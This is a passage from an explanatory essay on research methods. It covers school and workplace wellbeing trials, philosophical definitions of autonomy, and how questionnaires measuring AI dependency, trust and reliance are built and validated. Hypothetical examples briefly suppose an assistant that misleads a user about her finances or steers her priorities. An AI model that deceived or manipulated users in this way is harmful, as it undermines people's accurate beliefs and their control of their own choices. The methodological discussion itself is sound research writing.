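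Poor teaching is not a good explanation for the result, because pupils attended nine of the ten lessons on average and teachers covered 83% of the curriculum. But the pupils gave the course 4.7 out of 10 and hardly practised at home. The comparison schools also already taught social and emotional skills, so the trial shows only that mindfulness was no better than that teaching. A randomised trial of 62 English primary schools had a similar result. *Passport to Success*, a summary by the trial's funder, Kavlifondet, reports that a course on social and emotional skills had no significant effect on anxiety or depression.

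MYRIAD could still have missed a benefit to a minority. If one pupil in six improved by 0.3 standard deviations and the others did not change, the average improvement would be 0.05, which is just compatible with the result for depression. An equally large harm to one pupil in six would also be compatible with that result.

Kuyken and colleagues concluded that the trial did not support the lessons, although they could have used one favourable result to present it as a success. An economic analysis using a general measure of health-related quality of life put the probability that the lessons were cost-effective at 83%. That figure came from a tiny difference that could easily have been due to chance, and the probability fell below 40% when the researchers used the main outcomes instead.

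### Signs of harm

On five of MYRIAD's 28 secondary outcomes, pupils who had the mindfulness lessons did slightly worse. For example, they reported more hyperactivity and inattention at both follow-ups, and their teachers reported more emotional symptoms after a year. With 28 outcomes measured twice, one would expect about three significant differences by chance, split between better and worse, but there were six, all for the worse. Because the outcomes are related to one another, this is weaker evidence of harm than it would be if they were independent. Kuyken and colleagues suggest that asking children to notice unpleasant feelings may have made things harder for some of them.

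Schools Week's *Some mental health schemes actually increased emotional difficulties finds landmark trial* also reports adverse effects on some pupils in four of the five programmes that England tested under its Education for Wellbeing scheme. One was Youth Aware of Mental Health, a set of five lessons using role play. The Mental Elf, a website that summarises mental health research, reports that where schools delivered these lessons as intended, pupils improved at first but had more emotional difficulties at the long-term follow-up. The effect size was 0.08 (confidence interval 0.02 to 0.14).

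*Where to next for universal school‐based mental health interventions?* cites a review in which a third of the high-quality studies of school programmes reported at least one negative outcome. About half of these appeared only in subgroups, such as younger or poorer pupils. Studies that test many outcomes in many subgroups will find some bad results by chance, so the one-third figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests each study ran.

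*Do no harm* (Foulkes and Stringaris, 2023) argues that the programmes may have caused some of the extra distress. In a reply, Venturo-Conerly, Osborn and colleagues (2023) agree that schools should avoid harm but point out that most young people with a mental illness get no treatment, especially in poorer countries, which makes a small benefit more valuable.

### Two answers from the same workplace

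Jones, Molitor and Reif (2019), in *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?*, evaluated a programme at the University of Illinois by comparing participants with non-participants and, separately, by comparing randomly assigned groups. They invited 12,459 employees to join a study in 2016, and 4,834 agreed. They randomly chose 3,300 to be offered a health screening, a questionnaire about habits and a choice of activities, including tai chi and help with giving up smoking. The other 1,534 could not take part in the programme. 56% of those offered the programme completed the screening and questionnaire.

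Most earlier studies of such programmes had relied on people who chose to take part. Jones and colleagues made the same kind of comparison among the 3,300, between those who completed the first step and those who did not. Over the next year, those who completed it had medical costs $137 a month lower and went to the campus gym on 3.5 more days, which made the programme look like good value.

The randomised comparison sets everyone with the offer, including those who ignored it, against everyone without it. Because 44% of the first group did not complete even the first step, any effect on the participants is diluted. The researchers corrected for this by dividing the difference by the share who took part. For days at the gym per year, the calculation is

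$$\text{effect on participants} = \frac{\text{average with offer} - \text{average without offer}}{\text{share who took part}} = \frac{-0.062}{0.56} \approx -0.11$$

The method works because random assignment gives both groups about the same mix of people who would accept the offer and people who would ignore it. Those who would ignore it cancel out when the groups are compared, provided that receiving the offer does not affect them. The estimated effect is about a tenth of a day less at the gym each year, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

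| First-year outcome | Participants minus non-participants | The same, adjusted | Randomised estimate | The same, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending per month | −$137 | −$104 | +$18 | +$52 |
| Days at the campus gym per year | +3.5 | +2.2 | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| Ran in a local race (percentage points) | +5.9 | +2.4 | +0.3 | −1.1 |
| Left the job (percentage points) | −8.0 | −6.3 | −2.2 | −2.3 |
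| Ever had a health screening (percentage points) | +7.3 | +6.1 | +6.0 | +5.6 |

The two methods agree only on health screening, which the programme increased. None of the other randomised estimates in the table is statistically significant.

Most of the apparent saving on medical care existed before the programme began. In the 13 months beforehand, people who later took part had cost $115 a month less than those who did not. They had also visited the gym more often and were more likely to have run in local races.

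Jones and colleagues tried to remove such differences statistically, using better data than most evaluators have, including past insurance claims, gym entries, race results, salaries and a detailed survey. Adjustment removed only about a quarter of the $137 gap. The randomised estimate of the effect on spending is imprecise, but its 99% confidence interval narrowly excludes the adjusted saving of $104. The researchers had not planned the comparison of participants with non-participants in advance, but this is less of a concern than usual because they were using a standard method to show how it can go wrong.

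Comparing participants with non-participants can also miss an effect on both groups. In the randomised comparison, the programme raised the share of participants who thought management gave priority to health and safety by 8.7 percentage points. Yet among employees offered the programme, participants and non-participants hardly differed. The offer itself may have improved both groups' opinions, in which case comparing them would miss the change. The 8.7-point estimate would also be too high, because it is correct only if the offer had no effect on non-participants. Similarly, if a company gave all its staff an AI assistant, comparing heavy and light users could miss an effect on everyone.

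Of 42 outcomes, only screening and this opinion of management changed significantly in the first year. The effect on opinion then faded, and after 30 months the trial still showed no sign of lower spending or healthier behaviour. Its confidence intervals excluded 84% of 112 earlier estimates of how wellness programmes affect medical spending and absence from work, including 21 of the 22 estimates from randomised trials. Self-selection by volunteers therefore cannot fully explain why the earlier estimates differed. Jones and colleagues suspect that journals were less likely to publish disappointing results.

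### A survey of British workers

*Employee well-being outcomes from individual-level mental health interventions* (Fleming, 2024) uses survey data on 46,336 workers in 233 British organisations to compare those who had taken part in well-being schemes with those who had not. Participants in most schemes were no better off. Volunteering was the exception and was associated with higher well-being, as Inspiring Workplaces' *Workplace Health Benefits Fall Short in Enhancing Employee Happiness and Well-being* (2024) notes.

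The study is cross-sectional, so it compares people at a single time and cannot show how they felt before they joined a programme. Stressed people may be more likely to sign up for a stress course. If the course helped them, they might end up feeling about the same as colleagues who had never needed it, and the survey would show no benefit. People who already feel well may have more energy to volunteer, which could make volunteering look beneficial even if it had no effect. It would be inconsistent to accept the result for volunteering and explain away the others, or the reverse. In the publisher's announcement, *Study finds no evidence that individual-level mental health interventions improve employees' well-being* (2024), Fleming refers to "the lack of any benefit", a stronger claim than the headline makes or this design can support.

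### Faults that recur

Evaluators often measure something closer to what a course teaches than to the result people want from it. *The Efficacy of Resiliency Training Programs*, a meta-analysis of randomised trials, found that general courses in coping with stress raised resilience scores by 0.37 standard deviations within three months, across 13 trials with 782 participants. Their effects on depression and quality of life were favourable but not statistically significant. Courses focused on trauma did reduce depression, so higher resilience scores can accompany a benefit people want. But for each outcome, at most one study followed people for six months or longer.

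Many evaluators also ask people to describe themselves after a course has taught them what a good answer looks like. The anxiety questionnaire in the UK Resilience Programme included nine questions meant to identify children who were answering to please, but the evaluators did not use them in the 2010 analysis. Teaching can also lead people to rate themselves lower. Straight after the MYRIAD lessons, pupils rated their own mindfulness slightly lower than the comparison group did. They may have become less mindful, or ten lessons on wandering attention may have made them notice how often their own attention wandered.

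Bias in comparison groups formed without random assignment is harder to correct than it looks, because it can go in either direction. In Illinois, the people who took part were already healthier, which made the programme look more effective than it was. In England, some schools picked pupils for the workshops that started mid-year because they seemed to need help, and these pupils differed from the comparison group on five of six outcome measures before the workshops began. Many of the schools that held workshops fortnightly enrolled the entire year group, so the comparison pupils came from other schools and were on average poorer and lower-attaining. Challen and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis using only the weekly workshops that began in September, which included 373 of the roughly 1,600 workshop pupils. The groups there were well matched, and the results were similar.

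## Deciding what would count as lost autonomy

The Army promised less PTSD and then reported that soldiers described themselves more favourably. Researchers who study AI assistants could even more easily report a different outcome from the one they set out to measure, because philosophers have never agreed on what autonomy is, whereas doctors broadly agree on what PTSD is. Before collecting data, researchers need to decide what they would accept as evidence that users lost autonomy, and as evidence that they did not.

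To show that people lost nothing by using AI assistants, a study would have to rule out any loss large enough for someone to care about. The MYRIAD trial did something similar when it ruled out a worthwhile average benefit from mindfulness lessons. Researchers would still have to define what people might be losing.

Suppose a woman planned her household budget every month until two years ago, when she connected an AI assistant to her bank account. The assistant now sets her spending limits, moves money into savings and answers when she asks whether she can afford something. Her bills get paid, but she hasn't made a budget herself since and couldn't make one now. Whether she has lost autonomy depends on the definition and on details that her bank statements wouldn't show.

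### Whether she wants to live this way

Under one family of definitions, people are autonomous when they act on the desires they want to act on. In a 1971 paper, summarized in Pomona College course notes, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, which are desires to do something, from second-order volitions, which are desires that a particular first-order desire be the one that moves you to act. A smoker who craves a cigarette but doesn't want the craving to make him smoke has a first-order desire that conflicts with his second-order volition. Frankfurt was writing about free will, but later philosophers adopted his account as a model of autonomy.

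If the woman wishes she did her own accounts, but gives in and delegates them every month, she resembles Frankfurt's unwilling addict and isn't governing herself in this part of her life. If she is glad to be rid of the job, she has a better claim to be governing herself, even if she could no longer go back to doing it. Frankfurt imagined an addict who is delighted with his addiction. The addict's will is not free, because he would take the drug whatever he thought about his addiction, but Frankfurt held that he takes it "freely and of his own free will".

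Frankfurt also described creatures, including some adult humans, who have no view about which of their desires should move them to act. Plenty of people are probably like this about a chore they have handed to an assistant. They tried it once, it worked, and they never thought about it again. If researchers use a questionnaire to ask such a person whether she endorses the arrangement, she will answer, but she may have formed her opinion while reading the question.

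Gerald Dworkin, another philosopher, at first also required people to identify with their desires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, he later dropped this requirement. His revised view requires, among other things, that people be able to ask themselves whether they identify with their desires. On this view, the woman who never thinks about her budget may be autonomous, as long as she could think about it. To show that she had lost autonomy, researchers would have to find that she had become unable to raise the question.

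On accounts like Frankfurt's, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) explains, it makes no difference where a person's wishes came from or whether she has her facts right. Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, objected to a related view on the ground that someone could be so thoroughly conditioned that all her desires fitted together and none of them was really hers. His own conditions, which Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes, concern how a desire developed:

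- She did not resist its development when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention.
- Her lack of resistance did not come from anything that inhibits self-reflection.
- Her reflection was minimally rational and involved no self-deception.

If the assistant's monthly summaries kept wrongly describing the woman as bad with money, and she gave up planning because she believed them, she might still be entirely content. Nothing would then be wrong on Frankfurt's account, but something probably would be on Christman's, since she would presumably have objected if she had seen how she came to be content. Researchers can't observe an objection that never happened, so they can only approximate it, perhaps by telling her now and watching what she does. They also can't infer a loss of autonomy from heavy influence alone, because Christman accepts that a person could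 autonomously want her choices to be formed in almost any way.

### Relationships, abilities and feelings

Feminist philosophers objected that such accounts describe people as if they made up their minds alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) reviews "relational" accounts that they proposed instead. On some of these, autonomy requires self-trust and self-respect, which can be strengthened or weakened by how other people treat us.

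Baumann (2008), in *Reconsidering Relational Autonomy*, separates accounts on which relationships help cause autonomy from accounts on which they are part of what autonomy is. A researcher who takes the causal view would measure the woman's self-trust and ask whether the assistant changed it. On the other view, living under someone else's command may already be a loss of autonomy, whatever a test of her self-trust shows. Some philosophers hold this even about people who freely chose their situation. Critics reply that "autonomous" then becomes a label for ways of life the philosopher approves of. A study that used such a definition would have the same problem, because it would count everyone who delegates a lot as having lost autonomy by definition.

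On relational accounts, an assistant can also support autonomy. Some philosophers use "scaffolding" to mean the surroundings and technology that make autonomous living possible. If the woman's husband had always handled the money, an assistant that explained her own finances to her might be the first scaffolding she had. More self-trust is not always better, though. The encyclopedia entry mentions a brash teenager who is confident in his judgment without good reason.

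Philosophers commonly hold that autonomy requires both competence and authentic desires, and much writing on AI and autonomy borrows this distinction. A few philosophers require only competence and equate autonomy with a set of abilities. On their view, the woman may have lost some autonomy even if she is happy and the assistant serves her perfectly.

How much autonomy she has lost depends on the standard used. Nearly all adults have what philosophers call basic autonomy, and nobody falls below that threshold by giving up budgeting, so a study that counted people below it would find almost no effect. Few people, if any, reach ideal autonomy, with or without AI, so a study that counted people short of the ideal would include almost everyone from the start. Measuring a change therefore requires a graded score. It also requires specifying a domain, because a smoker can be autonomous in general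 but not about cigarettes.

Many psychologists use the word differently. In self-determination theory, which Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed, autonomy is a basic psychological need that people satisfy when they act willingly and experience their actions as their own. It does not require independence, since a person can willingly rely on someone else. If the woman always hated budgeting, she may feel more autonomous now than before, which is a gain under this definition, even though she would feel the same if the assistant were misleading her.

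### Situational disempowerment

Sharma and colleagues wanted a definition they could apply to chat records. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are inauthentic, or her actions are misaligned with her values. An interaction with an assistant is disempowering to the extent that it moves her in any of these directions.

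They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. An assistant might lead him to believe the forest is degraded scrubland. It might press him, without his noticing, into ranking economic needs above a landscape he cares about. Or he might know the facts and what he thinks about them but, short of time, submit an AI-drafted comment that does not express his position.

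They use "values" to mean guiding principles that hold across situations, not passing preferences. It may matter a great deal if the assistant decides how much money the woman sends to her parents, but it hardly matters if it picks her supermarket. Being poor does not count as disempowerment in this sense, because she may know what she values and act on it and still be unable to afford it.

The condition about true beliefs sets this definition apart from Frankfurt's and Christman's and brings it closer to accounts on which people govern themselves only if they can recognise the reasons they actually have. If two people do whatever their assistants recommend, and only one assistant is accurate, their habits are identical, but only the person with the inaccurate assistant ends up with false beliefs. Oddly, measured disempowerment could therefore fall as assistants became more accurate, even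 while people became less able to spot an error.

### Whether a lost skill matters in itself

Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment by outcomes rather than capacities. The man in the forest example counts as disempowered because the comment he sent did not express what he thought, even though he could still have written his own. They do not consider the sailor with GPS disempowered, because a person can lose a capacity without suffering any of the three outcomes.

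They treat deference the same way. Children defer to their parents, and some adults choose relationships in which they give up authority. A doctor controls a patient's access to medicines and much of what she understands about her health, which creates a potential for disempowerment. Whether the patient is actually disempowered depends on whether the doctor acts in what the patient considers her own interest.

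Someone who values the capacity itself could object to the comparison with GPS because a budget, unlike a ship's position, depends on what the person cares about. Many people find out whether they care more about the holiday or the piano lessons by having to choose between them, and a woman who stops making such choices may have fewer settled priorities for an assistant to follow. Sharma and colleagues could accept this, because they make an exception for skills that people need to sense or act on their values. The two sides would then disagree only about the factual question of whether budgeting is such a skill.

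A capacity also protects people if circumstances change. The assistant might start making mistakes, or its owner might double the price or begin promoting its own loans. If the woman can still plan, she can notice the change and leave. Researchers who measured only her beliefs, judgments and actions while everything was going well would see no difference between her and someone who could no longer plan.

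The more philosophical reply is that being able to run one's own life is valuable regardless of the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this idea to explain why it is disrespectful to overrule a competent adult for her own good, even when she is making a mistake. But the same entry also raises the question of why the capacity should have value apart from its results when someone uses it to harm herself. The reply would also apply to every lost capacity unless its defenders say which ones they mean. The woman probably can't churn butter either, and nobody considers that a problem. If they answer that the important capacities are those people need to direct their own lives, their position is again close to that of Sharma and colleagues.

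Sharma and colleagues themselves write that "what matters is the capacity to sense, evaluate, and respond". They are contrasting a person's own powers with whether the world turns out as she would like, so this doesn't flatly contradict their choice to leave capacities out, but it does show how hard it is to define empowerment without mentioning them. That choice was partly practical, because privacy restrictions limited them to single conversations, which can't show someone losing a skill over two years. Researchers who can test the same people repeatedly have less reason to leave capacities out.

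The next table applies the definitions to four versions of the woman's story. In all of them, she could once plan a budget and now can't.

| Definition | Content, and the plan fits her priorities | Wishes she planned for herself, but keeps delegating | Content because the assistant wrongly convinced her that she was bad with money | Content, but wrongly believes that her loan is nearly paid off |
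|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement (Frankfurt) | No loss | Loss | No loss | No loss |
| History (Christman) | No loss | Probably a loss | Loss | No loss |
| Self-trust (some relational accounts) | No loss | Depends on why she gives in | Loss | No loss |
| Competence alone | Some loss | Some loss | Some loss | Some loss |
| Felt autonomy (self-determination theory) | No loss | Loss | No loss | No loss |
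| Situational disempowerment | No loss | Loss, if her values are at stake | Loss | Loss |

Only asking people how they felt would detect one of these four women, while only testing their skills would detect all four but could not tell them apart. Averaging the two measures into a single autonomy score would hide even more, because a woman who gained in one respect and lost in another would appear unchanged. Researchers would do better to choose two or three constructs, name them precisely and report them separately.

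### From construct to evidence

Each construct needs a sign that researchers can observe, and every such sign has some other possible explanation.

| Construct | Observable sign of a loss | Rival explanation | Result that would point to a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | She says she would rather plan for herself, but goes on delegating | She is giving the answer that sounds responsible | She takes up an offer of help to start planning again |
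| History of the desire | She objects when she learns how the assistant steered her | Nobody likes hearing that something steered them | She changes the arrangement and does not merely complain |
| Self-trust | She asks the assistant to confirm decisions she has already made | She is being careful because a mistake would be costly | She asks just as often about trivial purchases |
| Competence | She can't make a workable budget unaided | She never could, or she is only rusty | An earlier test shows that she could, and an hour's practice does not restore the skill |
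| Felt autonomy | She says her choices feel less her own | A hard year has made everything feel that way | She feels this only about decisions that involve the assistant |
| Accurate beliefs | She misstates her debts | Many people misstate their debts | Her errors match the assistant's errors |
| Authentic value judgments | Her priorities move towards the assistant's suggestions | The assistant gave her good reasons | People who get opposite suggestions move just as far the other way and can't explain why |
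| Actions that fit her values | Her spending departs from priorities she wrote down earlier | She changed her mind, or the boiler broke | The gap is wider where the assistant decides than where she does, and she regrets it when she sees it |

To test for lost autonomy in value judgments, researchers could randomly give some people an assistant that recommends clearing debts first and others one that recommends building up savings first. If each group adopts whatever its assistant recommends, the priorities may have come from the assistants. But both recommendations can be sensible, and people with good judgment change their minds after hearing a sensible argument. The researchers would therefore also have to ask people for their reasons and show them the opposing case. Those who had thought it through should be able to say what would change their minds.

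All of these signs can also move in the other direction. If the woman states her debts more accurately than she used to, or than similar people do, that is evidence of a gain in autonomy, and researchers should report it as readily as they would a loss.

### Measures with misleading names

Researchers often use an existing questionnaire whose title sounds right instead of building a new measure. This can lead to what psychologists call the jingle fallacy, which is assuming that two measures capture the same thing because they share a name. It can also lead to the jangle fallacy, which is assuming that two measures capture different things because their names differ.

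The term "AI literacy" is used for both self-ratings and test scores, which invites the jingle fallacy of assuming that two measures capture the same thing because they share a name. Verí (2026), in *Beyond AI Literacy*, pooled three studies in which people rated their own AI literacy and also took a test of it. The correlation was 0.055 (95% confidence interval −0.047 to 0.156), so self-ratings account for about 0.3% of the variation in test scores. By comparison, two objective tests in one of those studies correlated at 0.58. The three studies came from a single research programme and used versions of the same self-rating questionnaire, so the figure may not hold elsewhere, but it is still a strong reason not to substitute one kind of score for the other.

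"Dependency" is just as hard to define. One scale that Verí reviewed covers preoccupation with AI, negative consequences and withdrawal, much as one might describe an addiction. Sharma and colleagues rate "reliance and dependency" by how well a person functions without AI. The woman with the budget might score very low for preoccupation because she never thinks about the assistant, yet be unable to manage her money without it.

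Research on trust and reliance risks the jangle fallacy, which is treating one thing as two because it has two names. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, describe research on "demonstrated trust", which researchers may assess by watching whether people follow AI advice. Other researchers would call that reliance. Trust as an attitude is different, and a fall in it can be a good sign. In a study that Verí describes, Israeli adults who knew more about how to interpret AI-generated information tended to trust generative AI less.

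Researchers define "appropriate reliance" in different ways. Raees and Papangelis found three schemes for classifying reliance in the 22 studies they reviewed. A person who starts with a wrong answer and then accepts correct advice shows "appropriate reliance" under the scheme used in ten of the studies, but "beneficial over-reliance" under the scheme used in two others.

The choice of scheme can change the results as well as the labels. Suppose an assistant gives the woman wrong advice on 100 questions. (The numbers are invented.) On 50 of them her first answer is right, but after seeing the advice she switches to a wrong answer on 10. On the other 50 her first answer is wrong, and she corrects 5. She finishes with 55 wrong answers. In the traditional scheme, all 55 count as overreliance. In a scheme that dates from 2023 and that ten of the studies use, researchers look only at the questions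 she first got right:

$$\frac{10 + 45}{100} = 55\% \qquad\qquad \frac{10}{50} = 20\%$$

She had already made the other 45 errors before she saw any advice. For a study of autonomy, 20% is the more useful figure because it isolates what the advice changed, but it leaves out any mistakes she would have caught herself if the assistant had not confirmed them.

### Choosing a baseline

The 20% figure compares the woman with herself a minute earlier. Most research on appropriate reliance works this way. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people answered alone, saw the advice and then could answer again. Only about five measured how much AI advice improved accuracy compared with no advice. Asking for a first answer works well for a single decision, but it can't show what two years of delegation have done, because her unaided answers may already have got worse.

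Slower changes can be measured against three main baselines: the same person before she used AI, a similar person who does not use it, and a person who uses the older tools and advisers that AI replaced. These comparisons can give opposite answers. Suppose the woman scores 50 out of 100 on a test of unaided planning. She scored 60 two years ago, so by the first comparison she has lost 10 points. Similar women who do not use AI now average 55, so by the second she has lost 5. Similar women who leave their money to a human adviser average 45, so by the third she has gained 5.

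Her earlier score fits the ordinary meaning of "erosion" best, and it allows for the fact that some people were always bad at budgeting. But her life has changed in other ways since then. If the women without AI also scored 60 two years ago, half of her decline has causes other than the assistant. Many people also started using AI before anyone tested them, and a teenager who has never made a budget has no earlier skill to lose. Deskilling would then mean never learning to budget, and only a comparison with other people could reveal it.

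Comparing an AI user with similar people who do not use AI controls for changes that affect everybody. But those people still get help from other sources, such as spreadsheets, banking apps and relatives' advice. If one study's comparison group uses spreadsheets and another's has no tools at all, the measured effect of the same assistant may differ between the two studies.

Comparing AI assistants with older tools and advisers is the fairest way to decide whether AI is worse than what came before. Someone who has always followed an adviser's instructions may be as unpractised at making decisions as someone who follows an assistant's. But this comparison can be too generous to AI. An assistant that is no worse than a domineering adviser is not necessarily good for autonomy, and many people who now ask an assistant about money never had an adviser and used to work it out themselves.

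For most practical decisions, the relevant comparison is with what each person would have done without the assistant, which differs from person to person. Researchers can learn this with little effort by asking people how they handle a task before giving them an assistant for it. The same assistant could lead a careful spreadsheet user to lose a skill and give someone who never opened her bank statements her first clear view of her money.

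## Asking people about themselves

If a researcher asks the woman who gave up budgeting how she used to plan her month, she will probably give a usable answer. It is harder for her to say whether her judgment about money has got worse since then. She would have to remember how good it used to be and assess how good it is now. She would also have to separate the assistant's influence from everything else that has happened to her in two years, which researchers find hard even with a control group.

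A user's own account is still the best evidence of whether her spending feels like her own choice, or whether she regrets letting the assistant cancel a holiday. Asking her can also reveal reasons that a log of her keystrokes might miss. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, asked 319 people who used generative AI at work why they had or hadn't thought critically about its output. Among those who hadn't, one salesperson had a daily quota to meet and risked losing the job, and a marketer left the checking to another part of her team.

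Interviewers can also ask people what they mean. Someone who says "I depend on it" might panic without her assistant or might just find it handy. But people can be sincere and still wrong about why they did something, and even a persuasive account of becoming less capable doesn't measure the change in ability.

### The main questionnaires

Psychologists who work with self-determination theory measure felt autonomy. Chen, Vansteenkiste and colleagues (2015) tested one such scale on 1,051 young people in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States. People rate statements such as "I feel a sense of choice and freedom in the things I undertake", and other items cover frustrated autonomy, such as feeling forced to do things. The scale is about life in general, so the effect of a bad job could easily hide the effect of a chatbot. Researchers can reword the items to refer to an assistant, but they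 then need to validate the new questionnaire.

Hou, Zhu and colleagues developed a scale of how students use AI in *Measuring Undergraduate Students' Reliance on Generative AI during Problem-Solving*. It has four factors, or groups of related items. Reflective use includes revising prompts and reading the answers critically. Cautious use means spotting errors and sometimes discarding the output. Thoughtless use means pasting in the task and copying the answer. Collaborative use means discussing the output with classmates.

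The S-TIAS measures trust with three items. McGrath and colleagues shortened it from the 12-item Trust in Automation Scale, which includes the statement "I can trust the system".

The scale of preoccupation, negative consequences and withdrawal that Verí reviewed is called the Generative AI Dependency Scale. Its developers, Goh, Hartanto and Majeed, ran six studies with 1,333 people in the United States and Singapore. The developers began with 30 items based on research into internet and smartphone addiction and kept 11, according to *Adaptation and validation of the generative AI dependency scale* (Alkan, Boduroğlu and Yıgıter, 2026). They dropped tolerance, a standard sign of addiction, because people who get more out of AI with practice aren't necessarily becoming addicted. Sample items include "My decisions are often influenced by generative AI", quoted in *Generative AI dependency and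 perceived learning outcomes among university students* (Li, Zhang and Yang, 2026), and "I get frustrated or irritable when I am unable to use generative AI", quoted in *Association between perceived usefulness of generative AI for learning and generative AI dependency* (Liu and Liu, 2026).

*Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale* (2026) describes six scales of AI dependency or problematic use.

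### How researchers check a questionnaire

Researchers normally check the content of a scale's items before calculating anything. Each item should reflect what the scale is meant to measure and little else. On the *GAI Dependence Scale*, a rival to the scale by Goh and colleagues, agreeing with "I intend to increase my usage of GAI to enhance performance" counts towards dependence, although anyone who had found a useful tool might agree. The item about decisions has a milder version of this problem, because good advice ought to influence decisions. The items on negative consequences require people to have noticed that heavy use hurt their performance, so someone who didn't notice the harm would score low.

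A questionnaire can also miss part of what it is meant to measure. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that their scale may not adequately capture reliance on AI to identify the problem. This is a serious gap for a study of autonomy, since deciding what the problem is may matter more than writing up the solution.

The next step is factor analysis, which looks for groups of items whose answers rise and fall together. Hou and colleagues found their four groups in 800 responses from a game-design task, then tested the grouping on 730 further responses and on 1,173 from a task in which students drafted a policy. Hossain and Nawmi (2026), in *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing*, instead started with four types of reliance derived from theory, wrote 20 items and gave them to 382 American undergraduates. The answers fitted five groups better than four, because using AI deliberately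 and evaluating its output critically formed separate groups. Hou and colleagues had found much the same split between reflective and cautious use, with different items, in another country. The split is probably real, which means that someone can be very skilled at prompting and still believe whatever the AI says.

Factor analysis suggests how many things a questionnaire measures, but researchers have to decide what to call them. A factor named "cautious use", for example, includes spotting errors, which people can do only if the AI makes some. As assistants improve, scores for caution could fall without anyone becoming less careful.

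Researchers then check whether the items work in the same way for different groups. A simple model of an answer is

$$\text{answer} = \tau + \lambda \times \text{dependency} + \text{error}$$

where λ (lambda) is how strongly the item reflects dependency and τ (tau) is the starting point for a person whose dependency is zero on the scale used. Suppose a translator and a retired teacher are equally dependent on AI, but the translator's employer insists that she use it. An outage will annoy her more, for reasons that have nothing to do with dependency, so τ is higher for people like her. If it is half a point higher on every item, translators will appear half a point more dependent than retired teachers when they are not. To compare averages fairly, researchers need both λ and τ to be the same in each group, which they call scalar invariance.

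Hossain and Nawmi found scalar invariance between men and women, between students who were and weren't the first in their family at university, and between science and non-science students. Alkan and colleagues translated the dependency scale into Turkish, tested it on 640 people, and reported a stricter form of invariance across eight groupings, including users and non-users of AI. But only 48 of the 640 were non-users, so a difference between users and non-users would have been hard to detect. It is also unclear what non-users' ratings of their distress at losing access to AI mean.

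Scores should also be stable over time, unless the person has changed. Scores on the original dependency scale correlated at 0.87 over one week. That correlation would be just as high if everyone's score had fallen by a point, because it depends on people's relative positions. In a study of eroding autonomy, the items must also mean the same thing to the same person a year later, which a one-week retest can't establish.

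The hardest test for a questionnaire is whether people's answers match their behaviour. *Understanding critical thinking in generative artificial intelligence use* (Lau, Low and colleagues, 2026) presents a scale that does comparatively well. Its 13 items cover verifying AI output, wanting to understand it and reflecting on its use. According to Verí, people who scored higher judged more accurately whether claims were true in a fact-checking task with a GPT-powered assistant. This result compares different people, so it doesn't establish that someone whose score falls has become worse at fact-checking.

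The evidence for the other scales is more limited. Hou and colleagues compared students' answers with their chat histories, but only for groups with high scores, so they would have missed any low scorers who pasted just as much without admitting it. S-TIAS scores changed when researchers made a system more or less trustworthy, and they predicted whether people intended to rely on it, which may differ from their actual reliance. Higher scores on the original dependency scale were associated with worse task performance and critical thinking, but Alkan and colleagues collected no outside measure for the Turkish version. Behaviour is not a suitable check on measures of felt autonomy, because a person can follow every suggestion and still feel entirely free.

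### Why consistent answers can still be wrong

Papers that introduce a questionnaire nearly always report its internal consistency, usually as Cronbach's alpha. For *k* items with an average correlation of $\bar r$ and similar spreads,

$$\alpha = \frac{k\bar r}{1+(k-1)\bar r}$$

Alpha therefore rises if researchers add items, even loosely related ones, or ask nearly the same question repeatedly. Twenty-four items with an average correlation of only 0.3 have an alpha of 0.91. Neither practice makes the questionnaire better at measuring what it is supposed to measure. Four measurements of a person's head would have an alpha close to 1 but would be a poor test of intelligence.

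The four withdrawal items in the Turkish dependency scale have an alpha of 0.92, which implies an average correlation between items of about 0.74. Alkan and colleagues accept that a narrow set of items can raise alpha without being a better measure. They argue that these items are not redundant, because a second statistic, the average variance extracted, is also high at 0.84. But this statistic also summarises how closely the items correlate, so four rewordings of a single question would score at least as high.

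A high alpha can be a warning that a scale measures something unintended. Verí gives an overall alpha of 0.84 for the scale by Hou and colleagues, which combines reflective and thoughtless use. Unless the researchers reversed the thoughtless items before calculating alpha, students who reported more reflective use probably tended to report more thoughtless use too. Students also reported more of both in the game-design task than in the policy task. The scale may therefore partly measure how much students used AI overall.

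### Three distortions

People can change their standard of judgment between one questionnaire and the next, which psychologists call response shift. Suppose a man rates his own writing at 7 out of 10, uses an AI assistant for a year and then rates his writing at 5. He may write worse, or a year of reading polished drafts may have made him a harsher critic. Researchers can test this by having him rate the same letter by a stranger both times. If his rating of the letter also falls by two points, from 5 to 3, the fall in his own score probably comes from a change in his standard. This works only if he judges himself and the stranger by the same standard.

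People also answer as they think they should, as soldiers may have done on the Army's GAT. Lee and colleagues showed workers examples of critical thinking, such as checking the tone of an AI-written email, before asking whether they had done any. The examples helped workers understand the question, but may also have suggested which answer was respectable. An employee whose company has just bought an expensive AI system may instead exaggerate how much she relies on it. Anonymity helps, and so does asking people what they did the last time they used AI instead of what they usually do.

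The other distortion comes from a person's style of answering. Some people agree with most statements, whatever the topic, and this can make two unrelated scales appear related. Suppose a researcher measures reliance on AI (*X*) and forgetfulness (*Y*), which in truth have nothing to do with each other. Both scales load 0.5 on the same answering style (*S*), and all three have a standard deviation of 1:

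$$X = 0.5S + e_X \qquad\qquad Y = 0.5S + e_Y$$

The leftover parts, $e_X$ and $e_Y$, are unrelated to the style and to each other, so the correlation between the scales comes entirely from the style:

$$r_{XY} = 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$$

The style accounts for only a quarter of the variation in each scale, but the resulting correlation of 0.25 would be highly significant in a survey of several hundred people. Surveying more people would only make the false result look more certain.

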